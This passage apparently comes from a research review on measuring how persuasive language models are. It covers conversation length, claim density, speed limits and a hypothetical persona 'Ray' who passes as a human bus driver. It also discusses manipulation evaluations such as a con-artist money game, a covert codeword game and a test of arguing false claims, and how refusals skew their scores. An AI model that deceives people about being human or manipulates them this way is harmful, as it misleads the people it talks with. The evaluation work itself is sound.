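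GPT-4 tried to persuade each participant in one of four ways. Two were written messages, one generic and one tailored to the participant's background and opinions. The other two were six-turn conversations in which GPT-4 either argued directly or conducted a "motivational interview", a counselling technique that helps people find their own reasons to change. Of the two control groups, one got a message about board games and the other had a conversation about them.

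The researchers expected the interview to have the largest effect, followed by the direct conversation, the tailored message and the generic message. Both theories they were testing supported this order. One is that people are easier to persuade when a message fits their situation. The other is that people change their minds more when they think actively about an argument, which a conversation should encourage.

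The results did not follow this order. The persuasive versions shifted attitudes by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, and the generic message did about as well as the tailored one and the direct conversation. The interview was often the weakest and had no significant effect in the immigration experiment.

The interview's weak effect fits well with the British results. The interview prompt forbade the model to introduce new arguments, and deep canvassing in the British study made the model hold them back. In both studies, the model persuaded less when it had to draw reasons out of people than when it could supply them.

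The direct conversation and the generic message differed in more than format, because only the conversation prompt included the participant's background. The tailored message is the fairer comparison, since the model had the background in both cases. The conversation did no better than either message.

GPT-4 was also given different roles in the two formats. For the single messages, it was told to act as an expert in crafting persuasive messages. For the direct conversation, it was told to act as an expert in psychology and persuasion, but also to imitate the way ordinary citizens try to persuade each other. Having to talk like an ordinary citizen is a kind of persona constraint, and it applied only in the conversation. If it made GPT-4 less persuasive, it could have hidden part of any gain from the conversational format.

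Argyle and colleagues checked whether the model made different arguments in the different formats. They had GPT-4o sum up the main argument of each text in one sentence, then mapped how similar the sentences were in meaning. The summaries from all four versions overlapped strongly, although the full texts were clearly different. This makes it less likely that one format was more or less persuasive because of its main argument. The formats could still have contained different amounts of evidence, since a text with two facts and a text with twenty can have the same one-sentence summary.

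### The AI's advantage over people

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), which pools the results of earlier studies, also found no significant difference between experiments with a single message and experiments with a conversation. This does not directly support Argyle and colleagues' finding, because the meta-analysis measures something else.

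The meta-analysis includes only experiments that compared a language model with human persuaders. Seven studies qualified, with 17,422 participants and 12 estimates. Each estimate is the model's effect minus the human effect, in standard deviations, so that results on different scales can be combined. On average, the models were more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations (95% interval −0.048 to 0.093), which is almost no difference.

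The comparison of formats shows whether this lead over humans is larger in conversation, not whether conversation persuades more. If a model and a human writer each shifted attitudes by 6 points with a message and 9 points in conversation, conversation would be 50% more persuasive. But the model's lead would be zero in both formats, so the meta-analysis would find no difference between them. It would find a difference only if conversation helped the model more or less than it helped people.

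The evidence is thin even on whether conversation increases the model's lead. That lead was 0.048 standard deviations smaller with single messages than in conversation, with an interval from 0.200 smaller to 0.101 larger (P = 0.525). If opinions on a 0 to 100 scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, the interval runs from conversation adding 5 points to the lead to conversation reducing it by 2.5. According to the paper's text, the test used eight estimates from single messages and four from conversations, but the paper's list of studies has seven and five.

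The format is also confounded with the model and the topic. In that list, every estimate for GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 comes from single messages, and every estimate for Claude comes from conversations. GPT-4 appears in both formats, but its messages were about health and its conversations about politics. When Hölbling and colleagues accounted for all three factors together, single messages were 0.494 standard deviations less persuasive than conversations, a highly significant difference. They warn against relying on this result, because a calculation that estimates six quantities from 12 results can fit chance patterns. The difference also grew tenfold when the model and topic were added to the calculation, so it isn't reliable evidence that either format is more persuasive.

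### Why the experiments disagree

The meta-analysis doesn't help here, because it used human persuaders as its comparison group and its result is compatible with either a large gain from conversation or none. The British and American experiments do conflict, because both compared a model's conversations with the same model's standalone arguments. Sample size explains some of the conflict. Each American experiment had about 310 people per version, while the British comparison for GPT-4.5 alone had about 3,550 people. Argyle and colleagues estimate that the American experiments could reliably detect only differences of more than about 1.5 points.

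The conflict is more serious if conversation adds a fixed number of points than if it multiplies the effect. A fixed gain of 3 points would have roughly doubled the effects in the American experiments, which should have detected it. But if conversation increases a model's effect by about half, as it did for both GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, then effects of 2.5 to 4 points would grow by only 1.25 to 2 points. Differences that small are close to the limit of what the American experiments could detect. The experiments are therefore good evidence that conversation doesn't always add 3 points, but only weak evidence that it adds nothing.

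Small samples explain the disagreement about tailoring even better. In the British study, giving the model information about the person increased its effect by 0.43 points on average (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64). Argyle and colleagues had too small a sample to detect a difference of that size, so their null result doesn't contradict the British result.

The conversations also differed in length. The number of turns was similar, but American participants spent a few minutes at most on the message or conversation, while British participants chatted for nine minutes on average. If much of the gain comes from extra material, a shorter conversation should produce a smaller gain. The results fit this explanation, but neither study randomly assigned people to longer and shorter conversations.

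The choice of model probably affects the overall size of the effects more than it affects the gap between formats. Two versions of GPT-4o, released under the same name in August 2024 and March 2025, differed by 3.5 points in the British study, as much as a conversation and a message did. GPT-4 was older than both, so its smaller effects are unsurprising. It may also have been worse at using conversation to persuade, but nobody tested it under the British conditions.

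The way the researchers measured opinions may also have contributed to the smaller American effects. Hackenburg and colleagues asked about the exact policy the model had argued for. In the immigration experiment, Argyle and colleagues averaged answers about border spending, the number of immigrants and visas for workers, and a good argument about one of these might leave the other two unchanged. Differences between the audiences can't explain the smaller effects. Most of the American participants heard arguments against their own view, and in the British study the people who disagreed at the start moved further than average, by 15.2 points compared with 9.4.

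The best estimate is that a conversation of about nine minutes with a model that is free to use facts is roughly 50% more persuasive than a 200-word message, at least right after the conversation. Ray's ten-minute chat is about that long, but he has to type slowly, keep his messages short and leave out the statistics, so chatting may add much less to his persuasiveness.

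## Testing the effect of limits on length and speed

Ray sends two or three sentences at a time and makes the resident wait for them, because a 300-word reply in under a second would show that he isn't a retired bus driver. Tests in which a model has to pass as human often impose limits like these. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had judges chat with a model and a person at the same time and then pick the human. They capped messages at 300 characters, told the models to keep most messages under 30 characters, and added a delay of about 0.3 seconds per character to imitate typing. A message at the cap therefore took at least a minute and a half to arrive. Under these rules, and playing an introverted 19-year-old, GPT-4.5 passed as the human in 73% of its games. It didn't have to change anyone's mind about policy, and a 30-character message would have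 left it almost no room to argue for a bus tax.

The best evidence on how much limits on length and speed reduce persuasiveness comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the 2026 study in which AI beat elite debaters. In one of its experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down and shortened its messages without giving it a persona.

### Five groups of human persuaders

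Between October 2025 and May 2026, the researchers ran four experiments totaling 18,978 conversations. The 6,923 persuadees chatted by text with either an AI or one of 295 human persuaders, and the researchers didn't tell them which. In the first three experiments, each persuasive conversation was about one of ten UK policies, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the state pension age. The two sides took strict turns, and a typical conversation lasted six turns and 14 minutes.

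The study used six models in total, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the policy conversations, they all used the information prompt that had worked best in the 2025 British study, so the results show what models can do with a good strategy.

The human persuaders came from five groups. The first two were laypeople, with ordinary online participants in one and winners from a four-round persuasion tournament in the other. The third was the elite debaters, who chose their issues, did research in advance, held about five practice conversations each and could win £1,000 cash bonuses. The fourth was elite debaters who had also used a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, review their results and see what the AI would have said at key moments. The fifth was professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations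 in their careers.

The AI was more persuasive than all five. It led the debaters by 4.6 points and the coached debaters by 4.1, which suggests that coaching barely helped. It led the canvassers by about 6 points, although they were experienced and shifted attitudes by about 7 points themselves.

Some of this lead may come from how the chat was set up. The researchers turned off copying and pasting to keep AI-generated text out of the human messages, and the human persuaders couldn't start typing until their partner had replied. They had to write every message on the spot, while the AI could produce several paragraphs almost instantly. Human persuaders might have done better with prepared answers.

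### Holding the AI to a debater's pace

One version of the AI in the second experiment had to write messages about as long as the debaters' and reply about as slowly. Its targets were the debaters' averages from the first experiment, which were 51 words per message and 92 seconds per reply.

The delay was easy to impose. The software held back each reply for a random time centred on the target. Length was harder, because the models followed instructions about word counts only loosely, and some regularly wrote too much while others wrote too little. The researchers therefore reset each model's target every day. If E is the debaters' average, M is the model's average so far and p is the share of the planned sample already collected, the formula is:

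next target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

Suppose a model has averaged 60 words per message with 40% of the sample collected. Its next target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6, which is 45 words. If it averages 45 words from then on, its final average will be 51. The method corrects the average but lets individual messages vary, so it is looser than a rule that Ray may never send more than three sentences.

| | AI without limits | AI with limits |
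|---|---|---|
| Words per message | About 294 | About 55 |
| Delay before a reply | Under 1 second | About 92 seconds |
| Fact-checkable claims per conversation | About 37 | About 12 |
| Attitude shift, in points | 13.9 | 9.7 |
| Lead over coached debaters, in points | 4.1 | 0.0 |

The limits reduced the AI's effect by 4.2 points. Subtracting that from 13.9 leaves 9.7, so roughly 70% of the effect remained, even though each message was less than a fifth as long.

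Under the limits, the AI kept most of its effect on the persuadees, which matters more for comparing a constrained test with free writing than whether the AI still beat people. The abstract describes the result as a tie between the constrained AI and the coached experts, which makes the limits sound more damaging than they were. The AI lost its entire lead because the experts were also very persuasive, at nearly 10 points.

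### Fewer claims, smaller effects

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI is more persuasive mainly because it delivers more information. They measured information by claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in one conversation. Software picked the claims out of each message and then checked them against the web.

Persuasion rose with claim density. A straight line relating each condition's average number of claims to its average effect accounted for 89% of the variation in effect between conditions. The fit was about equally good among the human groups alone and among the AI versions alone.

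The researchers plotted the number of claims on a logarithmic scale, on which each doubling counts the same. This helps explain why the AI could lose two-thirds of its claims but less than a third of its effect. Going from 12 claims to 37 is about 1.6 doublings. If the missing claims caused the whole loss of 4.2 points, each doubling was worth about 2.6 points. The first 12 claims would then produce most of the effect, and the next 25 would add much less.

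On this reading, a Ray who made only three claims in a conversation, a quarter as many as the constrained AI, would lose about 5 more points, leaving him with less than 5. This estimate extends the line beyond the comparison it comes from, but it suggests that a ban on statistics could reduce Ray's persuasiveness more than his slow typing. He could still make other kinds of claims, such as that the last bus leaves the hospital before the evening shift ends.

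The researchers also tested whether AI was still more persuasive than people after adjusting for the number of claims. When they excluded the constrained AI, people were an estimated 0.9 points less persuasive than AI at the same number of claims (95% interval from 3.0 less to 1.1 more). When they included it, people were an estimated 1.4 points more persuasive (0.1 less to 3.0 more). Neither difference was statistically significant, so the number of claims could explain most of the AI's lead.

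### Reasons for doubt about the claim count

An R² of 0.89 is less impressive here because it describes averages for a small number of conditions, and averaging removes most of the differences between individual people and conversations. The number of claims could predict these averages well but still be poor at predicting whether a particular resident changes her mind.

More importantly, nobody randomly assigned persuaders to make 12 claims or 37. Conditions with more claims also tended to have more words and faster replies, and any of these could have produced a similar line. The experiment did randomly assign the limits, but it changed length and speed together, so no group received short messages instantly or long ones slowly. The loss of 4.2 points is therefore the effect of both limits together, and the fall in claims is only a plausible explanation for it.

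Accurate and inaccurate claims persuaded people about equally. This is compatible with the claim account, since people have little chance to check what they read during a chat. But it counts against the idea that the AI is more persuasive because it has better evidence. It also makes it harder to separate the effect of claims from the effects of other things that come with them, such as volume or an air of expertise.

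A confident tone is one such rival explanation. Liu, Salvi and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a paid human try to steer people towards a right or wrong answer in a quiz (*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, 2025). People went along with Claude 67.5% of the time and with the humans 59.9%. Claude wrote about 70 words per question, and the humans about 14. When the researchers analysed five language features together, only the use of words like "completely" and "totally" explained a statistically significant part of Claude's lead.

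Despite that finding, word count could still be the larger influence. Its estimated contribution was 4.8 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for the emphatic words, but it missed significance because the estimate was so imprecise, with an interval from −1.4 to 10.9. DeepSeek v3, which the researchers tested in a follow-up, used emphatic words even more often than Claude but was less persuasive overall.

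The persuadees' ratings offer some support for the claim account. After each conversation in the British experiments, they rated their partner on seven items. The limits lowered the AI's ratings most on the two items about information. Ratings of its arguments and of how much persuadees had learned from it fell by about 12 points each, while ratings of how well it had understood them and of how enjoyable the conversation was fell by only 6 or 7 points.

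Ratings given after the fact are ambiguous, though. A resident who hasn't changed her mind about the bus tax may conclude that the argument must have been weak. Her low rating would then result from the failed persuasion, so it couldn't explain why the persuasion failed.

### Short messages without a delay

Another experiment limited only the length of the model's responses and added no delay. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they believed, then had a model try to talk them out of it. In the first of two studies, 1,290 people talked with GPT-4. One version of the model had to keep its responses as short as possible while still being persuasive.

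This instruction cut the model's output from 1,226 words per conversation to 588, and the number of claims from 26.2 to 17.7. Belief in the conspiracy theory fell by 13.8 points on a scale from 0 to 100 with the short version, compared with 10.9 with the standard version. After adjusting for people's initial beliefs, the short version reduced belief by an estimated 2.69 points more than the standard version, with a 95% interval from 1.49 points less to 6.90 points more.

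The two studies are just about compatible, although the conspiracy results lean against the claim account, since a third of the claims disappeared without any visible loss of persuasion. The cut from 26.2 claims to 17.7 is only a little over half a halving. At 2.6 points per halving, the expected loss is about 1.5 points, which is right at the edge of the interval. By the researchers' own calculation, the conspiracy study could reliably detect only differences of 6 or 7 points.

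The short version of GPT-4 made much less effort to build rapport but kept most of its evidence, and the share of its claims that were specific and factual hardly changed. The British models seem to have done something similar. Their messages became 81% shorter, but they made only 68% fewer claims, so they must have fitted more claims into every hundred words unless the constrained conversations had many more turns. A model can evidently keep its facts when space is short, provided that its role allows it to talk that way. Ray is supposed to be chatty, and if he uses one of his three sentences to talk about the weather, he loses a larger share of his argument than the short version of GPT-4 did.

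Costello and colleagues also tested a version of the model that was not allowed to use evidence or reasoning. It still said that the theory was false, but relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. Belief fell by 3.8 points, and the adjusted gap from the standard version was 7.17 points (2.83 to 11.39).

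This result supports the role of information more strongly than the British correlation does, because random assignment determined who got the version without facts. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the number of facts, because the prompt also removed reasoning and sources. Together with the result for short responses, it suggests that a persuader needs some relevant evidence but can leave out a fair amount of it without becoming noticeably less persuasive.

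The experiment also does not show that Ray would be just as persuasive with short messages. The model sent three messages per conversation, and even in the short version they averaged nearly 200 words each, more than three times as many as the constrained AI's in Britain. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), answer length did not predict persuasion either, but length varied with one of the two factors that experiment manipulated, so its own effect is hard to isolate.

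### Delays without shorter messages

Speed might matter in two ways. Waiting could annoy people or make the persuader seem less capable, and it could take up time that the persuader would otherwise use for further argument. With a delay of 92 seconds, a person waits about nine minutes in total for six replies. Some people may therefore end the conversation earlier and see fewer claims, even if each message stays the same length.

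There is little evidence that moderate delays make a model look worse. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) gave 240 people writing and advice tasks to do with GPT-4o. Its replies began after 2, 9 or 20 seconds, then appeared at the same rate for everyone. People who waited only 2 seconds rated the answers as less thoughtful and less useful than those who waited longer did. Many thought the delay meant the AI was deliberating, although some with long waits became frustrated or began to doubt its reliability.

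If the same holds for persuasion, the delay probably isn't why people thought the constrained AI had weaker arguments. But 92 seconds is more than four times the longest delay that Tan and colleagues tried, and their participants had a reason to wait patiently because they were asking for help with a task. A resident hearing a case for a tax she dislikes may have no such reason.

The limits also made the AI seem more human. Its rating on that item rose by about 7.5 points, and no other reported rating went up. *Beyond Words* (2025) describes earlier studies in which people found chatbots more human-like when they replied after a delay, even though people knew they were talking to a machine. Shorter messages could have had the same effect in the British experiment, which again can't separate the effect of length from that of speed.

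This change might have contributed to the 4.2-point loss, since people in Tomaino's experiments were harder to persuade when they believed they were talking to a human. The British researchers never asked persuadees whether they thought their partner was human, because most took part several times and the question could have affected their later conversations. The features that make Ray's disguise convincing could also make him less persuasive, even if they didn't make him leave out any arguments.

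### Donations and the follow-up

The fourth experiment measured behaviour instead of attitudes. Persuadees received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Some first talked to Claude Opus 4.6, others first talked to one of 18 canvassers, and a control group had an unrelated conversation. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI was told to explain concretely what a donation achieves.

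In the June version of the paper, Hackenburg and colleagues report that the AI raised the average donation by 17.2 pence over the control group's, while the canvassers raised it by 6.4 pence, a difference of 10.8 pence (95% interval 6.4 to 15.1). The AI persuaded 6.0 percentage points more people to donate than the canvassers did, and those who donated also gave more on average.

The result shows that the AI's advantage extends beyond answers on a rating scale, at least when a pound is at stake. The experiment didn't test limits on length and speed, because it had no constrained AI. We also can't assume that the 70% figure for attitudes applies to donations. In earlier work on petitions, conversations dense with information were less effective at getting people to act, so shortening messages might reduce persuasion less for donations than for attitudes, or it might reduce it more if it cuts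 the explanation of what the money does.

In September 2026, the researchers invited all the persuadees to a follow-up survey. It typically came ten months after the first two experiments, five months after the one with canvassers, and four and a half months after the donation experiment. The effects on attitudes had shrunk substantially for both human and AI persuaders. People from the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus, and the original conversation no longer had a detectable effect on how much of it they donated. The follow-up was not part of the original plan, and the people who answered it may differ from those who didn't.

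The 13.9 and 9.7 points both reflect people's views immediately after the conversation. The share of the effect that remains under the limits could be different months later, just as the advantage of a conversation over a written message had nearly vanished after one month in the earlier British study.

### What the limits imply for Ray

The constrained AI had a pace like Ray's, but it had no character to play, and the study included no standalone arguments. The 70% figure therefore compares one conversation with another. It can't show how a persona would add to the loss of persuasiveness caused by the limits, or how a constrained chat compares with unconstrained writing.

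We can make a rough estimate if the percentages hold across studies. In 2025, a free conversation with GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 had about 1.5 times the effect of a 200-word message from the same model. If a conversation at a debater's pace keeps 70% of that effect, it would have about 1.05 times the effect of the message. Ray's chat and his free argument would then be almost equally persuasive. But each figure has a margin of error, so the true ratio could easily be 0.8 or 1.3.

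The limits could also change the ranking of models, even if the average effect hardly changes. Suppose model A normally makes 40 claims in a conversation and model B makes 20. At 2.6 points per doubling, A should be 2.6 points more persuasive. If a cap on length brings both down to 12 claims, that lead disappears, and B could come out ahead if it is better at fitting facts into 55 words. The 4.2 points are an overall figure for the constrained AI, so they don't show whether this happened. But a developer who compares two models only through characters like Ray could easily miss a difference that would be obvious at full length.

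## Telling refusal from weakness in role-played tests

A model can also score badly as Ray because it refuses to play him. If it tells the resident that it can't pretend to be a bus driver, the chat gets the same score as one in which it played Ray and failed to change her mind. This confusion is most likely when the character is dishonest, and AI companies have used such characters to judge how manipulative their models are.

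### Two games from OpenAI

OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card*, from February 2025, explains the rules of MakeMePay and MakeMeSay, two games that are each played between two language models. In MakeMePay, the prompt tells the tested model that it is a successful con artist talking to someone who has just received money. The other model, GPT-4o in these tests, is told that it has received $100 and should be rational about how to use the money.

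OpenAI ran 1,000 conversations per comparison and measured how often the con artist got any payment and what share of the available money it got. GPT-4.5 got paid most often, in 57% of its conversations. But deep research, an OpenAI system built for long research tasks, took the largest share of the money, at 21%. GPT-4.5 often asked for only two or three dollars, which helped it get paid often but limited its share.

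In MakeMeSay, the tested model gets a secret codeword and has to lead its partner into saying it first. The model wins only if the partner, told about the game afterwards, can't work out the codeword. GPT-4.5 won 72% of the time and deep research 24%.

Neither game is much like arguing for a bus tax, because the partner has no opinion for the model to change. Getting someone to say "crate" also takes a different skill from answering objections. OpenAI reports no results for MakeMePay without the con artist persona, so its results can't show whether the persona makes a model better or worse at getting money.

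Both games require the model to deceive its partner, which it may refuse to do. GPT-4.5 did not refuse to play MakeMeSay when OpenAI tested it in early 2025, so the company left out that game's results for versions without safety measures. By the autumn of 2026, a leading Anthropic model was refusing the game every time.

### Nine tests on the same fifteen models

Dementaviciute and colleagues observed this refusal when they compared nine automated tests, including both games. They used the same simulated persuadee, GPT-4.1 mini, and the same judge, GPT-4o, in every test that needed one. In three of the original tests, each model had acted as its own persuadee, so a model that was hard to persuade could have looked like a weak persuader.

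The fifteen models ranged from the small Llama 3.2 3B to Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model also took a standard test of knowledge and reasoning and another of following instructions, and the researchers combined the results into a general capability score. The last column of the table gives the correlation between each persuasion ranking and that score.

| Test | What the model has to do | What the score measures | Type | Correlation with capability |
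|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective Opinion | Raise support for a social or political claim | Change in the partner's stated view | Rational | 0.90 |
| Rationale | Justify preferring one debate argument to another | A judge's comparison with a text by GPT-4 | Rational | 0.65 |
| Reduce Meat | Persuade someone to eat less meat | Change in stated intentions | Rational | 0.63 |
| Rewrite Text | Make a human-written text more persuasive | Rating by a program trained on human choices | Rational | 0.58 |
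| Benign Request | Talk a reluctant partner into something harmless | A judge's rating of the attempt | Rational | 0.50 |
| MakeMeSay | Get the partner to say a codeword unnoticed | Share of games won | Manipulative | 0.58 |
| MakeMePay | Get money as a con artist | Average amount donated | Manipulative | −0.04 |
| False Claim | Make a false statement convincing | Share of answers that repeat it | Manipulative | −0.57 |
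| Mislead Debate | Defend a wrong answer against two other models | Shift in the others' answers | Manipulative | Left out |

Spearman's correlation, ρ, compares two rankings of the same n models. For each model, d is the difference between its two ranks:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Suppose one test ranks five models 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and another ranks the same models 3, 1, 4, 2, 5. The differences in rank are 2, 1, 1, 2 and 0, their squares add up to 10, and the rank correlation ρ is 1 − 60/120, or 0.5. The average correlation across the eight reliable tests was 0.25. Two tests with that correlation put a random pair of models in the same order about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

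Low agreement could just mean that each test is noisy. To check this, the researchers repeatedly split a test's items into random halves and compared the models' scores on the two halves. This gives a reliability score, which is 1 when the halves agree perfectly. The score was between 0.82 and 0.99 for eight tests. Mislead Debate reached only 0.74, partly because of a tight limit on message length, so the researchers left it out of most of the analysis.

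Reliability also allows a correction, which estimates how well two tests would agree if neither had any noise:

corrected ρ = observed ρ / √(reliability of one test × reliability of the other)

If both tests have a reliability of 0.81, correcting for noise raises an observed correlation of 0.50 to 0.62. Dementaviciute and colleagues used the low end of the plausible range for each reliability, which makes the correction as large as possible, but the average correlation rose only from 0.25 to 0.29. A true correlation of 0.7, a common standard for two measures of the same thing, would have produced the observed average only if the reliabilities were around 0.36.

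The weaker models accounted for most of the little agreement between the tests. The average correlation was 0.35 among the ten smaller models and 0.00 (interval −0.16 to 0.19) among the five frontier models. The tests fairly consistently rated very small models as poor persuaders, but they did not consistently rate any one of the strongest models as the best.

Five models is a small sample, and another five might have produced more agreement. The reliabilities also describe all fifteen models together, and five strong models are harder to tell apart than a strong one and a tiny one. Noise may therefore explain more of the disagreement about the strongest models than the correction suggests. But regulators care most about these models, and the choice of test could determine which one looks most dangerous.

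### Scoring a refusal as zero

Five of the seven academic studies behind these tests don't mention refusals. In their main results, Dementaviciute and colleagues scored a refused attempt as zero, the same as an attempt that persuaded nobody. They then recalculated everything without the refused attempts.

The choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose three models each hold 100 chats as Ray, and a refused chat moves nobody.

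| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chats refused | 60 | 0 | 10 |
| Attitude shift when it plays Ray | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| Score with refusals as zero | 4 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Score without refused chats | 10 | 6 | 5 |

If refusals count as zero, a model's score is the share of chats it accepts multiplied by its average effect in those chats. A then scores 0.4 × 10, or 4 points, and comes last. If refused chats are excluded, A comes first. If the models would shift attitudes by 9, 7 and 5 points when they write freely, the Ray test's correlation with free writing is −0.5 when refusals count as zero and 1 when they are excluded, even though the models' skill is the same.

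Both scores are useful. An official who wants to know how Ray would affect public opinion if someone set him up with model A tomorrow needs the score of 4, because A would refuse most of the work. Someone worried that a campaign will get around the refusals needs the score of 10, because the 4 doesn't show whether A is good at persuasion.

In the real comparison, leaving out refused and empty attempts raised the average correlation from 0.25 to 0.34. More than half of that increase came from Claude Fable 5.1's result in MakeMeSay. It refused every game, so its score of zero doesn't show how well it would have played. Nearly all the rest came from MakeMePay, which Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, refused almost every time.

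Of the fifteen models, Claude Fable 5.1 ranked in the top two on four of the five rational tests and in the bottom two on all three reliable manipulative tests. The manipulative tests alone would have made it look like one of the weakest persuaders.

### Refusing without saying so

Refusals are harder to count when a model doesn't say it is refusing. In False Claim, the model is asked to write a paragraph of misleading evidence for a wrong answer to a factual question, which the persuadee reads before answering. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused outright, but in 64% of its paragraphs it corrected the false claim instead of supporting it. Claude Fable 5.1 either refused outright or corrected the claim 84% of the time, while LG's EXAONE 4.0.1 32B did so only 12% of the time.

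How often each model declined largely determined its rank. The correlation between a model's rate of declining and its score was −0.81. More capable models declined more often, so on this test persuasiveness appears to fall as capability rises.

GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 91% of the paragraphs in which it argued the false claim, compared with 63% for the median model. If Sol's other paragraphs never misled the persuadee, its overall score would be about 33%. A model with only the median success rate that declined as rarely as EXAONE would score about 55%.

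The 91% may overstate how persuasive GPT-5.6 Sol is, because the model in effect chose which claims to argue. If it refused to argue the most absurd ones, the rest would have been easier to make persuasive. A fairer comparison would use only the questions on which all the models argued as asked, though there might be few of those. Also, GPT-4.1 mini, rather than people, labeled which paragraphs supported the claim.

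Scoring False Claim only on paragraphs that supported the claim raised its average correlation with the other reliable tests from −0.26 to 0.38. False Claim accounts for seven of the 28 pairs of tests, so this change would raise the overall average from 0.25 to roughly 0.4. Excluding only outright refusals made a smaller difference. Nobody has counted the quiet refusals in the other tests, so willingness may explain more of the disagreement between tests than these figures show, but a fair amount would probably remain unexplained.

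### How far eight tests can go

The five rational tests agreed with one another fairly well, at 0.56 on average. The three manipulative tests agreed neither with one another (0.03) nor with the rational ones (0.06). This is weaker evidence than it looks that rational persuasion and manipulation are separate skills. The researchers tried eighteen ways of grouping the tests, and the P-value for this split rose from 0.036 to 0.39 once they allowed for the other seventeen. The gap between the two kinds of test also shrank by more than half when they left out refusals, and by about two-thirds when they removed the effect of general capability.

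Dementaviciute and colleagues cite some outside support from an earlier comparison of six models in six manipulation tasks, where the rankings had an average correlation of only 0.055.

Reduce Meat tested fifteen models on two simulated people, one easy to persuade and one hard, and the models' rankings under the two personas correlated at −0.30. With fifteen models, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.27, so this isn't good evidence that the order truly reversed, but it makes it unlikely that the models would rank in nearly the same order under both personas. Both personas belonged to the persuadee, so the result isn't evidence about giving the persuader a character.

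The combined score for Reduce Meat was still reliable, at 0.82, probably because each random half of the conversations contained both personas, so the average of the two was about the same each time. A test can therefore give repeatable scores even when it averages conflicting results. The same could happen to a persona test that averaged Ray with a doctor and a student.

These results all depend on how GPT-4.1 mini responds to persuasion. When a Claude model replaced it in two of the tests, the new rankings correlated with the old ones at 0.77 and 0.83, so the choice of simulated persuadee matters somewhat. A model that gives in easily could also hide differences between strong persuaders, which might partly explain the 0.00 among the frontier models. The comparison is good evidence that one automated score can't replace another, but it can't show which of the rankings, if any, would hold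 for people.

### A ranking based on people

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, ranked models by their effect on 19,145 participants in two experiments. The chats were about raising the US federal minimum wage to $15 an hour and letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition. The first experiment, in August 2025, tested Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4. The second, in November 2025, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 again. These models are no longer current, but the design is close to what is needed to rank models fairly.

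Every chatbot in the first experiment followed its instructions. In the second, the only exception was a conversation in which Claude presented both sides instead of arguing for one. Refusals therefore had little effect on the scores, which reflect ability almost entirely, at least on these two topics.

The researchers measured the change in the share of people who took the model's side, rather than the change in average agreement. In the second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved the share by 18.7 points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. The order was the same on both issues. On the minimum wage, the gap between Claude and Grok was 6 points, or about three standard errors, while the gap between Claude and GPT-5 was about one standard error. The ranking is fairly secure at the top and bottom but not in the middle.

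These rankings are much more consistent than those from the automated tests, but Chen and colleagues used one format, one kind of task and two issues, so their rankings had fewer reasons to differ. Neither study can be used to check the other directly, because no model appears in both. Claude did well with people and on most of the rational automated tests. This is only weak evidence that those tests measure something real, because it comes from two different Claude models.

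The totals also make the ranking look more stable than it was. Half the chats used a plain instruction to persuade, and half used the information prompt that had worked best in the 2025 British study.

| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

GPT-5 went from first place to last, and the correlation between the two rankings is −0.4. That correlation means little by itself, because there are only four models and the standard errors are 2 to 5 points. But GPT-4.1 had shown the same weakness in August, when the information prompt cut its effect from 17.1 points to 12.7 and moved it from second place to last. A drop seen in two GPT models across two experiments is less likely to be due to chance.

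So an instruction about how to argue can change how models rank, even when all of them are willing to argue and the audience is human. The partisan role-play experiment found little effect from an assigned identity, but it tested only GPT-4, so it couldn't have shown a change in ranking. If Ray's plain talk suits one model and hampers another, leaving out the refusals won't make the ranking under his persona match the one from free writing.

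To look for an explanation, Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate each of 4,790 chats for its use of ten strategies. Suggesting something concrete to do, such as signing a petition, was associated with larger changes of opinion, and GPT-5 did this unusually often under the plain prompt. Citing sources and numbers made no detectable difference, which counts against the idea that the number of claims drives persuasion. These are only correlations, and a model may well wait until someone is starting to change their mind before it suggests a petition.

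### What the laboratories report

The main AI companies differ in whether they test persuasion and in which version of a model they test. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports only a MakeMeSay score for harmful manipulation. Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games against Grok 3 Mini, compared with 13% for the older Grok 4. xAI measured this before adding safeguards, which is the right way to measure ability, but it gives no refusal rate for the game. It concludes that the model poses no significant risk from advanced persuasion because it does poorly on a particularly simple test.

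The human results make that inference weak, because they suggest a model can be bad at sneaking a codeword into a chat and still be good at changing votes. Grok 4 also did poorly at MakeMeSay, the codeword test, and was the weakest persuader overall in both of the experiments by Chen and colleagues. Yet in the first experiment it moved more people than a campaign advertisement did, with shifts of 18.8 points versus 13.5 on tuition and 12.7 versus an estimated 5.9 on the minimum wage.

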